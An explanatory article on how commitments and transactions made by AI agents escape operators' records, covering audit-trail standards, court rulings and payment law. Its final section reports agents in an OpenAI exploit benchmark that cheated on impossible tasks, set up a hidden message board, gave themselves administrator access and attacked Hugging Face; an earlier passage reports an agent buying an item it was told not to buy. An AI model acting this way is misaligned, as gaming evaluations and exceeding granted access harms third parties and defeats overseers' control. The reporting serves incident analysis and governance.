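# Recording the commitments and transactions that AI agents make outside their operators' systems

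## What an unrecorded commitment is

An unrecorded commitment is an obligation that an organisation takes on, or appears to take on, without an entry in the records it uses to track what it owes. People have long made such commitments in meetings and over the phone. They became a technical subject when organisations began to give AI systems access to email, web browsers and payment accounts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, describes such a system, in which a model can respond to a user's request by emailing a colleague or completing a financial transaction on the user's behalf. Some of those emails and transactions change what the organisation owes but are never entered in its contract register or accounts.

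### Terms

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or making payments, with little or no step-by-step human direction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then plans the next step.

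The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and in whose interest it acts. (Reid and colleagues use the legal term "principal".) The counterparty is the person, firm or other agent that the operator's agent deals with.

A commitment is a statement or act that creates, or appears to create, an obligation for the operator, such as "We will hold that price until March." It counts as a commitment whether or not money moves. A transaction is a completed exchange, such as an order, a payment or a refund. One commitment can lead to a dozen transactions, or to none for months.

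*Empty Commitments* (2026) recounts two senses in which researchers on software agents have long used "commitment". The older sense is an agent's persistence in its own intentions. Later work treated a commitment as a relation between two parties, with a formal life cycle, and separated what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to. The later sense is the useful one for record-keeping, because an agent that writes "the company will pay" commits the company rather than itself. The obligation lasts until somebody discharges or cancels it, which may be long after the agent has finished its task.

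A system of record is the system an organisation treats as authoritative for a kind of fact, such as the ledger for money or the contract register for agreements. An approval workflow is the set of steps by which a person or rule authorises an action before it takes effect. In a typical purchase, an employee files a request, a manager approves it, and the system issues a numbered purchase order. The accounts department later checks the invoice against that order. The workflow stops bad purchases and records the good ones where everyone else can see them. An agent that buys outside the workflow skips both the approval and the record.

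### A $10,800 example

In this invented example, a company gives a purchasing agent authority to spend up to $5,000 per order. A supplier offers a service at $900 a month. The agent checks $900 against its limit and emails the supplier to accept for twelve months. Nobody raises a purchase order. The supplier starts work and sends an invoice for $900. The payment system applies the same $5,000 limit to each invoice, so it approves this one and pays it. The same thing happens the next month.

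The company now owes 12 × $900 = $10,800, more than twice what the agent could spend on one order, and nobody approved it. The running total passes $5,000 with the sixth invoice, but checking each invoice separately doesn't reveal this. If a manager notices the payments after three months and wants to stop, the ledger will show $2,700 paid and nothing outstanding, while the supplier has an email it can use to claim another $8,100. Whether such a promise binds the company is a legal question with its own case law, but the finance department needs to know about the claim even if it is disputed.

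Every control in the example worked as its designers intended. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), written for the consultancy PwC, describes a larger case of the same kind. A technology company runs separate agents for sales, accounting, procurement and pay. Each agent has proper permissions on its own platform, and every access review passes. A closed deal sets off a chain of actions across the four platforms, and no person reviews the economics of the whole chain. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 deals on which the company paid more in commission than it earned. PwC does not name the company and advises clients on such controls, so the case is best read as an illustration.

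### Logs, traces and audit trails

If the manager in the example looked for an explanation, the company would probably have plenty of technical data, but little of it would help.

An application log is the simplest kind of record. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines a log as a timestamped message from a service or other component, which need not belong to any particular request or transaction. In the example, it might be one line showing that the mail server accepted a message at 14:02. A trace follows a single request through all the services that handle it. An agent's trace covers the model calls, the tool calls and their results. Here it would show that the agent received the supplier's offer, called the model, and ran its email tool successfully.

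The trace may well not show what the email said. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which still had "Development" status in April 2026, tell developers not to record instructions, inputs or outputs by default. The arguments of a tool call (for an email tool, the recipient and the text) are also opt-in. There are good reasons for these defaults, since the content is often sensitive and storing it all is expensive. For production systems with those concerns, the conventions recommend storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace. But a company that switched tracing on and kept the default settings could show from the trace only that its agent sent an email, not that the email accepted a twelve-month contract. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an action as "covered" but not "recoverable", because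 its record lacks the fields needed to reconstruct it.

Unlike an audit log, an audit trail is meant to let someone other than its maker establish what happened, who did it and on what authority. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an *audit log* need only be a chronological record of system activities, while an *audit trail* must be sufficient to reconstruct a security-relevant transaction "from inception to results".

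A good trace can supply part of an audit trail, but an auditor would also need to know who approved the action. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that the OpenTelemetry conventions serve a developer looking for a bug. For a tool call, the conventions have fields for the tool's name, type and description, the arguments, the result and any error, but no field for who approved it.

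### Four tests for a record

The operator can rely on the record of a commitment only if it passes four tests: capture, attribution, recognition and integrity.

An act is captured if it left any entry in the operator's records. The $10,800 email is captured because the company's mail archive has a copy.

Attribution means that the entry names the agent that acted and the person or rule that authorised it. If the agent writes from a shared purchasing mailbox, the email names neither. Better logging would identify the agent but would not settle whether it had authority, because the $5,000 rule applies "per order" and doesn't specify whether a twelve-month contract is one order or twelve. When a person does approve an action, the approval also needs an entry, and software does not always make one. *Right to History* (2026) gives the example of LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, whose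 interrupt function pauses the agent but leaves no verifiable history.

Recognition requires that a person or program identify the message as an obligation and enter it in the system of record. That did not happen in the example. The email can sit in the archive for a year, complete and searchable, and still be missing from the contract register, because nothing in this company transfers obligations from archived messages to the register. No one will search the archive for a promise they have no reason to suspect exists.

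Nian and colleagues consider rules that a machine can check against a record. They show that if the record omits a field the rule depends on, compliance is undecidable, however many events the record holds. Suppose the company's rule is that no agreement may exceed $5,000 in total, and its ledger has a field for the invoice amount but none for the length of the contract. The company cannot tell from the ledger whether the agent broke the rule, even with twelve hundred invoices.

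Integrity means that later changes to the record can be detected. If an administrator can edit or delete archived mail without leaving a trace, the company's copy is weak evidence against the supplier's. Nian and colleagues rank protection on a scale from records that can be altered undetected, through cryptographic hash chains, to digitally signed records that an outsider can verify.

Other papers give similar lists. Nian and colleagues require a record to show five things: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. *Right to History* says people should be able to know what happened, prove it to third parties, and verify that the agent stayed within its authority. Neither list includes recognition as a separate item. Both papers treat the matter as a system security problem, concerned with what a program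 did and whether it was allowed to do it. A record can meet every condition on either list without showing what the firm owes as a result, which is an accounting question.

### How commitments escape

Some commitments go unrecorded because the agent uses a channel that nobody logs. An operator may record every call its agent makes to other programs' interfaces (APIs) and still miss what the agent types into a chat window on a supplier's website. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, warns that agents working through a browser or a desktop bypass the authorisation controls that organisations have built around APIs. A log attached to those controls would miss the same actions. A commitment made this way fails the capture test, and there is no record to apply the other tests to.

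Many agents work through an employee's login, which causes a different failure. South notes that services often log an agent's call in a way that can't be told apart from the employee's own. If the purchasing agent had used a buyer's mailbox, the record would show that the buyer accepted the contract. That is arguably worse than having no record, because investigators would turn to a person who knows nothing about the contract.

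An agent can also accept terms by filling in a form or clicking "I agree" on another firm's site. The counterparty then holds the best evidence, and the operator may not even have a copy of the terms. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, considers a case in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 and not to buy it, but the agent orders it anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The retailer could not have known that the user had ruled out a purchase, because the instruction never left the agent provider and the agent presented a valid access token, perhaps from an authorisation the user gave weeks earlier. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*,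 a legal commentary, observes that many apparent disputes over whether a contract exists are really about identity and authority. If nobody can establish who acted and with what authorisation, the analysis of the contract is "unstable from the start".

An agent may hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which may call on a third agent. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records the sub-agent's call to an outside service and omits the first agent's request, so the log shows which agent made the call but not where the task originated. Delegation (passing limited authority down such a chain) makes this more serious, because South finds no clear mechanism for narrowing the authority at each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that routes work among the agents, responsible for keeping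 audit trails coherent across agents and organisations. That rule is workable where such an operator exists, but two firms whose agents meet on the open internet may not have one. Reid and colleagues point out that each firm's logs stay on its own side of the boundary and are not joined by default.

The last way a commitment can go unrecorded is in free text that no system identifies as a promise, which is how the $10,800 went unrecorded. Unlike a purchase order, a reply such as "happy to go ahead on those terms" has no field for the amount, and the terms may be three messages earlier in the thread. Even if the operator logs the channel, gives the agent its own account and protects the archive against tampering, the commitment will be missing from the register.

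### Why agents differ from employees and from older software

Employees make unrecorded promises too. In *Why AI agent adoption is creating unseen risk across the enterprise*, an opinion piece for MarTech, Allen Martinez argues that in most organisations the finance chief could not produce a log of every human decision that affected last quarter's revenue. Martinez, who created a governance product for AI agents, offers no data for this, but it is hard to disagree with. He calls unlogged agent commitments and unexplained decisions a "Shadow Ledger" and grants that agents mostly sped up an existing problem.

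Speed and volume still make an agent's unrecorded commitments harder for an operator to find and reverse. Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor that agents take actions faster, and in greater numbers, than human reviewers can meaningfully examine. They add that once an action has reached another organisation, the operator cannot reverse it alone, and any remedy takes as long as people or legal processes need. A manager who reads a sample of last week's emails may find a bad promise only after the supplier has started work. An agent can also use email, chat, a browser and a payment service in one task, each with its own log or none, so a reviewer has to piece one deal together from several places.

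Memory is probably the larger difference. A manager can ask a buyer what she agreed with the supplier, and she will usually have some idea. When an agent's run ends, the next run starts without the promise unless some component stored it. *Empty Commitments* applies a check called anchoring, which tests only whether the agent wrote anything into the state it carries forward. The paper also covers promises that are defective from the start because the agent lacks the means to keep them. For example, an agent with no scheduler and no stored memory can still write "I will check again on Thursday".

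The evidence on how well models keep to their earlier statements within a single long exchange is indirect. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested six models as narrators of interactive stories, where they had to respect established facts and commitments. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a survival rate of 42% after 20 turns, and contradictions of established facts accounted for 40% to 68% of failures. These results may not apply to supplier negotiations, and newer models may do better. Still, an operator would be unwise to treat an agent's recall as the record of its commitments.

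Older business software could also bind a company. A stock program that reorders parts overnight creates real debts. But it can do so only through forms that its designers built, and each field on the form has a matching column in the system of record, so the system records the debt automatically. South similarly contrasts a click or a completed form, which is a clear, auditable grant of intent, with an email thread or a voice message, from which an agent must work out the scope of its authority. Where the instruction leaves a gap, the agent may fill it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) warns that agents could easily overstep their authority in this way, and gives the hypothetical example of one that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. In the purchasing example, the phrase "per order" left the gap. A conventional ordering program would have had a field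 for the length of the contract, or no way to accept a twelve-month contract.

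## Court rulings and legal analysis on promises made by software

A promise can bind an operator that has no record of it. In common-law countries such as the United States, Canada and Singapore, whether two parties have a contract generally depends on what each one's words and conduct would lead a reasonable person on the other side to believe, not on internal records. A supplier that receives "we accept for twelve months" from a company's purchasing address has no duty to check the company's contract register. The harder questions are whether a program's words count as the company's words, and what happens when the program promises more than the company wanted. Most of the law on both questions predates today's agents.

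### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. In February 2023, after Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the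 chatbot. Moffatt and the airline still could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

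The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Rivers found all five and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The ruling is well known but has limited legal weight. It does not bind courts, and Business Law Today, which treats it as a useful reminder to companies, acknowledges that it is not a court decision. In a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Sookman (2024)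 describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. Even that may overstate its relevance to AI, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used.

Rivers found that the chatbot had described a policy wrongly and that the airline had been careless, but did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Misrepresentation damages are meant to put the customer where they would have been without the false statement, while contract damages are meant to give them what they were promised. The difference hardly mattered in *Moffatt*, because Rivers measured the loss as the gap between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. It would matter a great deal to the supplier in the $10,800 example, which wants the remaining months of its contract and so needs a rule under which software can form contracts.

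### Statutes on contracts formed by programs

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, predates AI agents, but its definition of "electronic agent" is broad enough to cover a purchasing agent built on a language model. It defines the term as a program, or other automated means, that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual.

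Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) tells business readers that if their agent clicks "I agree" or places an order, they have probably agreed. The lack of human approval is therefore not a defence in itself. Section 14 leaves the content of the deal to ordinary contract law, so it does not determine whether "happy to go ahead on those terms" meant one month or twelve.

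The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Applying that condition is the main difficulty, and E-SIGN does not explain how to do it. Section 9 of UETA gives a little more guidance. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act, which a party can prove in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and make the user generally responsible for its results. The drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

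UETA also has a rule on mistakes, which mostly protects individuals. Someone who makes an error while dealing with a firm's program can undo the result if the program gave no chance to correct the error and the person acts promptly. A firm whose own program makes an error has no equivalent right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template for national legislatures from the United Nations' trade-law commission, addresses mistakes more directly. Under it, too, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. It attributes the system's actions by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on, and otherwise to the person who uses the system. As an exception, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have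 known, that the user did not expect it. The operator has to show both, so proof that the agent did something bizarre is not enough on its own. A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, but this one is a good statement of the problem that courts already face.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) concerned trades made by software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut off the market data that its quoting program needed, and the order book emptied. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, buying ether for them at whatever price was on offer. The offers came from B2C2's program, which was set to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data, about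 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. It had to show that B2C2 knew the other side was mistaken about the price, but no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority instead considered the programmer's state of mind. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same outputs, so their actions followed from choices their programmers had already made. The judges asked whether the programmer had set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and intending to profit from that. They found that he had not, and held Quoine in breach of contract for reversing the trades. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and on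 that test the error was obvious.

The majority's test is hard to apply to AI agents. In the $10,800 example, nobody at the company chose the twelve-month term in advance, and the developer of the underlying model has never heard of the supplier. A court might look instead to the employee who wrote the agent's instructions or to whoever was supposed to monitor it, or it might prefer Lord Mance's question. Under the first two approaches, the operator will need a dated copy of what it told the agent and a record of who saw which alerts.

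### Actual and apparent authority

When a human employee exceeds their instructions, courts apply agency law, under which one person (the agent) can change the legal position of another (the principal). The usual American reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that US courts often follow.

An employee has actual authority to do something if she reasonably believes, from what her employer has communicated to her, that the employer wants her to do it. If a human buyer had received the "$5,000 per order" rule, the dispute would be over whether she could reasonably read a twelve-month contract at $900 a month as twelve small orders. If she could, the company would be bound and no further inquiry would be needed.

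If the buyer lacked actual authority, the supplier can still rely on apparent authority. The supplier must reasonably believe that the buyer may make the deal, and that belief must be traceable to something the company did. The buyer's own claim that she can sign anything would not be enough. But the company gave her a purchasing address and a title, let her negotiate, and perhaps paid for things she had ordered before. Most suppliers would conclude from this that she could buy a $900 service.

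The spending limit does not affect this analysis because the supplier never saw it. The buyer may have to answer to her employer for exceeding a private limit, but that limit cannot make the supplier's belief unreasonable. The result changes if the supplier knew of the limit, for example from a notice in the company's purchasing terms, or if the deal was so far outside a buyer's normal business that anyone would have checked. A ten-year lease might be unusual enough, though twelve months of a $900 service probably would not be.

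The company could also become bound after the fact. A principal that knows the material facts ratifies an unauthorised act if it accepts the act or behaves in a way that only makes sense if it has accepted it. No person at the company knew about the twelve-month term when the payment system approved the first invoices, so the supplier would have trouble proving ratification from those payments alone. Once a manager has read the email, each further month of service that the company uses and pays for strengthens the supplier's case for ratification. An operator that discovers an unrecorded commitment should therefore decide quickly whether to object.

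A dispute arose in Toronto in 2026 after Zack Giacomelli contacted a BMW dealership about selling back his 2021 X3. *It's okay to stub your toe* (Canadian Auto Dealer, 2026) reports that the dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", offered him C$27,162.79 by text message, exactly what he still owed on the car, and booked an appointment to complete the deal. An employee later phoned to withdraw the offer, explaining that the chatbot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price. A manager maintained that the chatbot was only supposed to relay offers that humans had made, according to *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026). The dealership reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC asked about it.

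No court ruled on the offer, so the case shows only what a business will do under publicity. The legal question would have been close. The limit on Quinn's role was a private instruction that a customer could not see, and the dealership had put Quinn forward to discuss prices. On the other hand, a seller can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, and booking an appointment may not count as acceptance. The dealership might also have argued that a price matching the loan to the cent should have made Giacomelli suspicious. The incident database entry, OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), classes the offer as a malfunction. That is a fair engineering description, but an offer made by a malfunctioning program can still be binding.

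### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

All of this assumes that agency law applies to software, which Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter (lead drafter) of the *Restatement (Third)*, disputes. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), she describes agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and says it is the legal agent of neither. Mik's largely approving review, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), gives the reasons. Legal agency is a consensual relationship between two persons. The agent owes the principal loyalty, accepts the principal's control, and has to pay for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own. Software has no legal personality and no assets, and only a legislature could give it either, however technically sophisticated it becomes.

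If the agent is a tool, its email is the company's email, and the company cannot argue that the tool exceeded its authority any more than it could argue that about a fax machine. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that a California statute similarly prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the alleged harm autonomously.

DeMott would still borrow parts of agency law. She suggests that apparent authority could supply "anchor points for liability" when a firm presents a tool to outsiders as though it could act for the firm. Mik doubts that this is needed, because if the agent is a tool, its user is liable anyway. She also doubts that the doctrine fits, because it requires the outsider to perceive both a principal and someone acting for it, and a customer using a shopping bot on Amazon's site may see only Amazon. Rivers took much the same view of the Air Canada chatbot. The doctrine fits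 even less well when the customer cannot see the software or when two AI agents deal with each other. Mik's objection is strong for a chatbot on a company's own website, but weaker for a purchasing agent that writes to a supplier under its own name, says it is acting for the company, and asks for a quotation, since the supplier may well take the agent for a junior buyer.

Other scholars would apply agency law more fully. Samir Chopra and Laurence White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) proposes treating a program as its operator's agent for the purpose of making contracts, without making it a legal person in every respect. Agency law already explains why a principal is bound by deals it knew nothing about. Under a strict tool theory, the operator is liable for every erratic output, while under agency law it can escape a deal that no reasonable counterparty would have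 thought authorised. Lawyers who use a strict tool theory have to rely on the law of mistake for that limit. The two approaches may therefore lead to the same result in most cases but differ on who has to prove what.

The choice between the two views does, however, affect which records are useful to the operator. On the tool view, a record that the agent had authority up to $5,000 does little to help the operator in a dispute with the supplier. It may help the operator show that it took reasonable care, which was the issue in *Moffatt*, and it will help find the fault. It may not help recover the loss from the AI provider, since one large provider's commercial terms, according to Dickinson Wright, make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. On the agency view, the agent's authority can decide the case, but the most valuable record is of what the operator told the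 supplier. One email telling the supplier about the limit would be more useful than a perfect internal log of a limit that nobody outside the company had seen.

If agency law applied to AI agents, a company would also generally be treated as knowing whatever its agent knows, provided the fact matters to the agent's duties. If a purchasing agent reads a supplier's terms but overlooks the automatic renewal clause, the company could be treated as having had notice of it. DeMott thinks this rule might simplify litigation over opaque systems. Mik urges caution because the "knowledge" inside a neural network is hard to extract, and because an operator might be deemed to know everything its agent could infer. This concern is strongest for what a model learned in training. The documents an agent opened during a task are easier to identify, because a trace with content recording switched on will list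 them, and that trace could help the supplier as much as the company.

### Bills before the US Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. MeriTalk's article doesn't mention contracts, so the bill would seem not to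 cover an agent that accepts bad terms through a supplier's ordinary order form.

The bill is not law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, while Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced". On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would follow "if it passes", and noted that no federal statute on AI agent liability existed. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

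A bill with a similar name, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), is more relevant to commitments. Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It is mainly about competition and consumers' freedom to choose their agents, but an earlier draft, as summarised by Warner's office in *AI AGENT Act* (2026), would require agents to make clear to third parties that they hold valid authorisation. Such a duty would give counterparties something to check and make it harder for them to claim that they had reasonably assumed the agent had wider authority.

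### Proving what the agent promised

A counterparty that sues on a promise normally has to prove that the promise was made. In *Moffatt*, the standard was the balance of probabilities ("more likely than not"), and the main evidence was the customer's own screenshot. The airline did not dispute the screenshot and produced no chat log of its own. An employee had already conceded by email that the wording was misleading.

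Air Canada lost three further points because it did not produce documents. It had to prove its contractual defence, but it relied on the terms of its tariff without supplying a copy, so Rivers held that it had not proved the defence. The airline also denied Moffatt's account of the bereavement fare, which was based on an employee's quote by phone of about C$380 each way. Moffatt had to prove the fare as part of the claim, but the airline was best placed to know the real figure and offered none. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and used C$380. Finally, the airline wanted credit for a C$200 coupon, but Moffatt denied having accepted it and the airline had nothing to show otherwise, so it got no credit.

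US federal courts are stricter about adverse inferences. When a party loses electronic information that it should have kept for a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. The rule concerns information that once existed, so an operator that never logged its agent's web chats has not lost anything under the rule, although some statutes separately require logs to be kept.

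An operator without logs is still at a disadvantage in a dispute. If a supplier produces a screenshot of a chat in which the agent accepted a twelve-month term, the operator can say that the image is incomplete or forged, but it has no copy of its own to compare. In a US court, the supplier needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find the screenshot genuine, and testimony from the employee who took it is usually sufficient. The judge or jury then decides whom to believe. The operator can't call the agent as a witness, and running the model again may produce a different answer.

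Payment disputes differ because US law puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to charge the customer. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a credit card issuer that wants to hold the cardholder liable must prove either that the use was authorised or that the conditions for limited liability, which is capped at $50, are met. Unauthorised use means use by another person who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. Whether software counts as an agent therefore matters here too. In Luitel's example, an agent bought a shirt although the user had told it not to buy. If the agent resembles an assistant who borrowed the card, the issuer can argue that the user gave it apparent authority by connecting it to the account. If it is a tool, the issuer can argue that no other person used the card and that the purchase was the cardholder's own.

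The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and bank transfers. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised. But if a consumer gives someone a card, code or other means of access, transfers by that person don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Banks are likely to argue that this rule applies when a customer has given an AI agent a password. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that some US institutions already hold customers responsible for "opening the door" to such agents. When a senator asked who should bear the loss from an unauthorised transfer, the nominee, Rebekah Jurata, declined to take a position. The Act covers only consumer accounts, so a company whose agent moves money depends largely on its contract with its bank and on commercial payment law.

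Merchants also have trouble proving what a customer authorized. When a cardholder disputes an online purchase, the merchant can contest the dispute under the card network's rules with evidence such as the delivery address, a device identifier or earlier orders that the same customer did not dispute. If the card issuer verified the cardholder's identity at checkout, the loss from a fraud claim usually moves from the merchant to the issuer. All of this evidence connects a purchase to a person's account or device. An agent that shops with the user's login will match all of it, even when it buys something the user had forbidden. Payment companies are developing signed mandates that record what the user allowed the agent to buy.

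## Incidents in which agents acted unseen, and the records that exposed them

In a lawsuit, the counterparty tells the operator what its agent did. If nobody complains, the operator has to find the act in its own records, which can take weeks. The examples with the best-documented dates are from the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' systems without the company's knowledge. Those agents did not buy anything or sign contracts, but OpenAI, the affected organisations and outside investigators have published enough dates to work out which record exposed each act, who held it and how long discovery took.

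### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages.

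Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board between 8 and 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find out how ExploitGym was scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

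Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and that a combination of alerts exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and published the notice on 16 July. By then it had more than 17,000 logged events and could list the credentials the intruder had touched, but it did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later and fuller reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face built by matching its own logs with those the agent had left on an outside code sandbox.

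On 17 July OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual account activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where the agents kept their files in its records. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

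Accountants would call this reconciliation, the comparison of two independently kept records. It worked because each company had kept details that the other could check. Hugging Face's records contained the address of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had transcripts of the whole attack, but neither company made the connection until they compared their records.

OpenAI had also seen parts of the problem much earlier. An agent left the first message in Artifactory on 12 May, asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using Artifactory as a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network traffic, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Artifactory failed under the load on 4 July, and responders found that agents had given themselves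 administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or see the importance of the messages. The messages passed the capture test, since they sat on OpenAI's own server and some of its staff knew they were there. They failed the recognition test because those staff treated them as a side effect of a test.

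### What the surviving records could establish

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy that OpenAI made of the message board on 20 July, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs. Each transcript is a trace that also includes the model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought".

The agents' written reasoning gave some evidence of their motives, which Hugging Face could not get from its server logs. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. They seemed more interested in how the scoring program worked than in stealing answers. These conclusions depend on the written reasoning, which may not fully reflect why a model acts, but a business operator that stores no reasoning would have less evidence.

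Agents also made something close to commitments on the board. They assigned work to one another, claimed ownership of shared tools and passed tasks on to other agents. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents that investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents recruited others for experiments that could ruin the recruit's own task. One recruiter's message ended "please honor commit", apparently a reminder of a promise to take part. No person at OpenAI had authorised any of these arrangements.

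The investigators took a long time to work out who had made them. Agents on the board chose their own names, such as PHASEONE10841. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. To connect a message to an agent, they had to find the point in a transcript where the agent wrote it.

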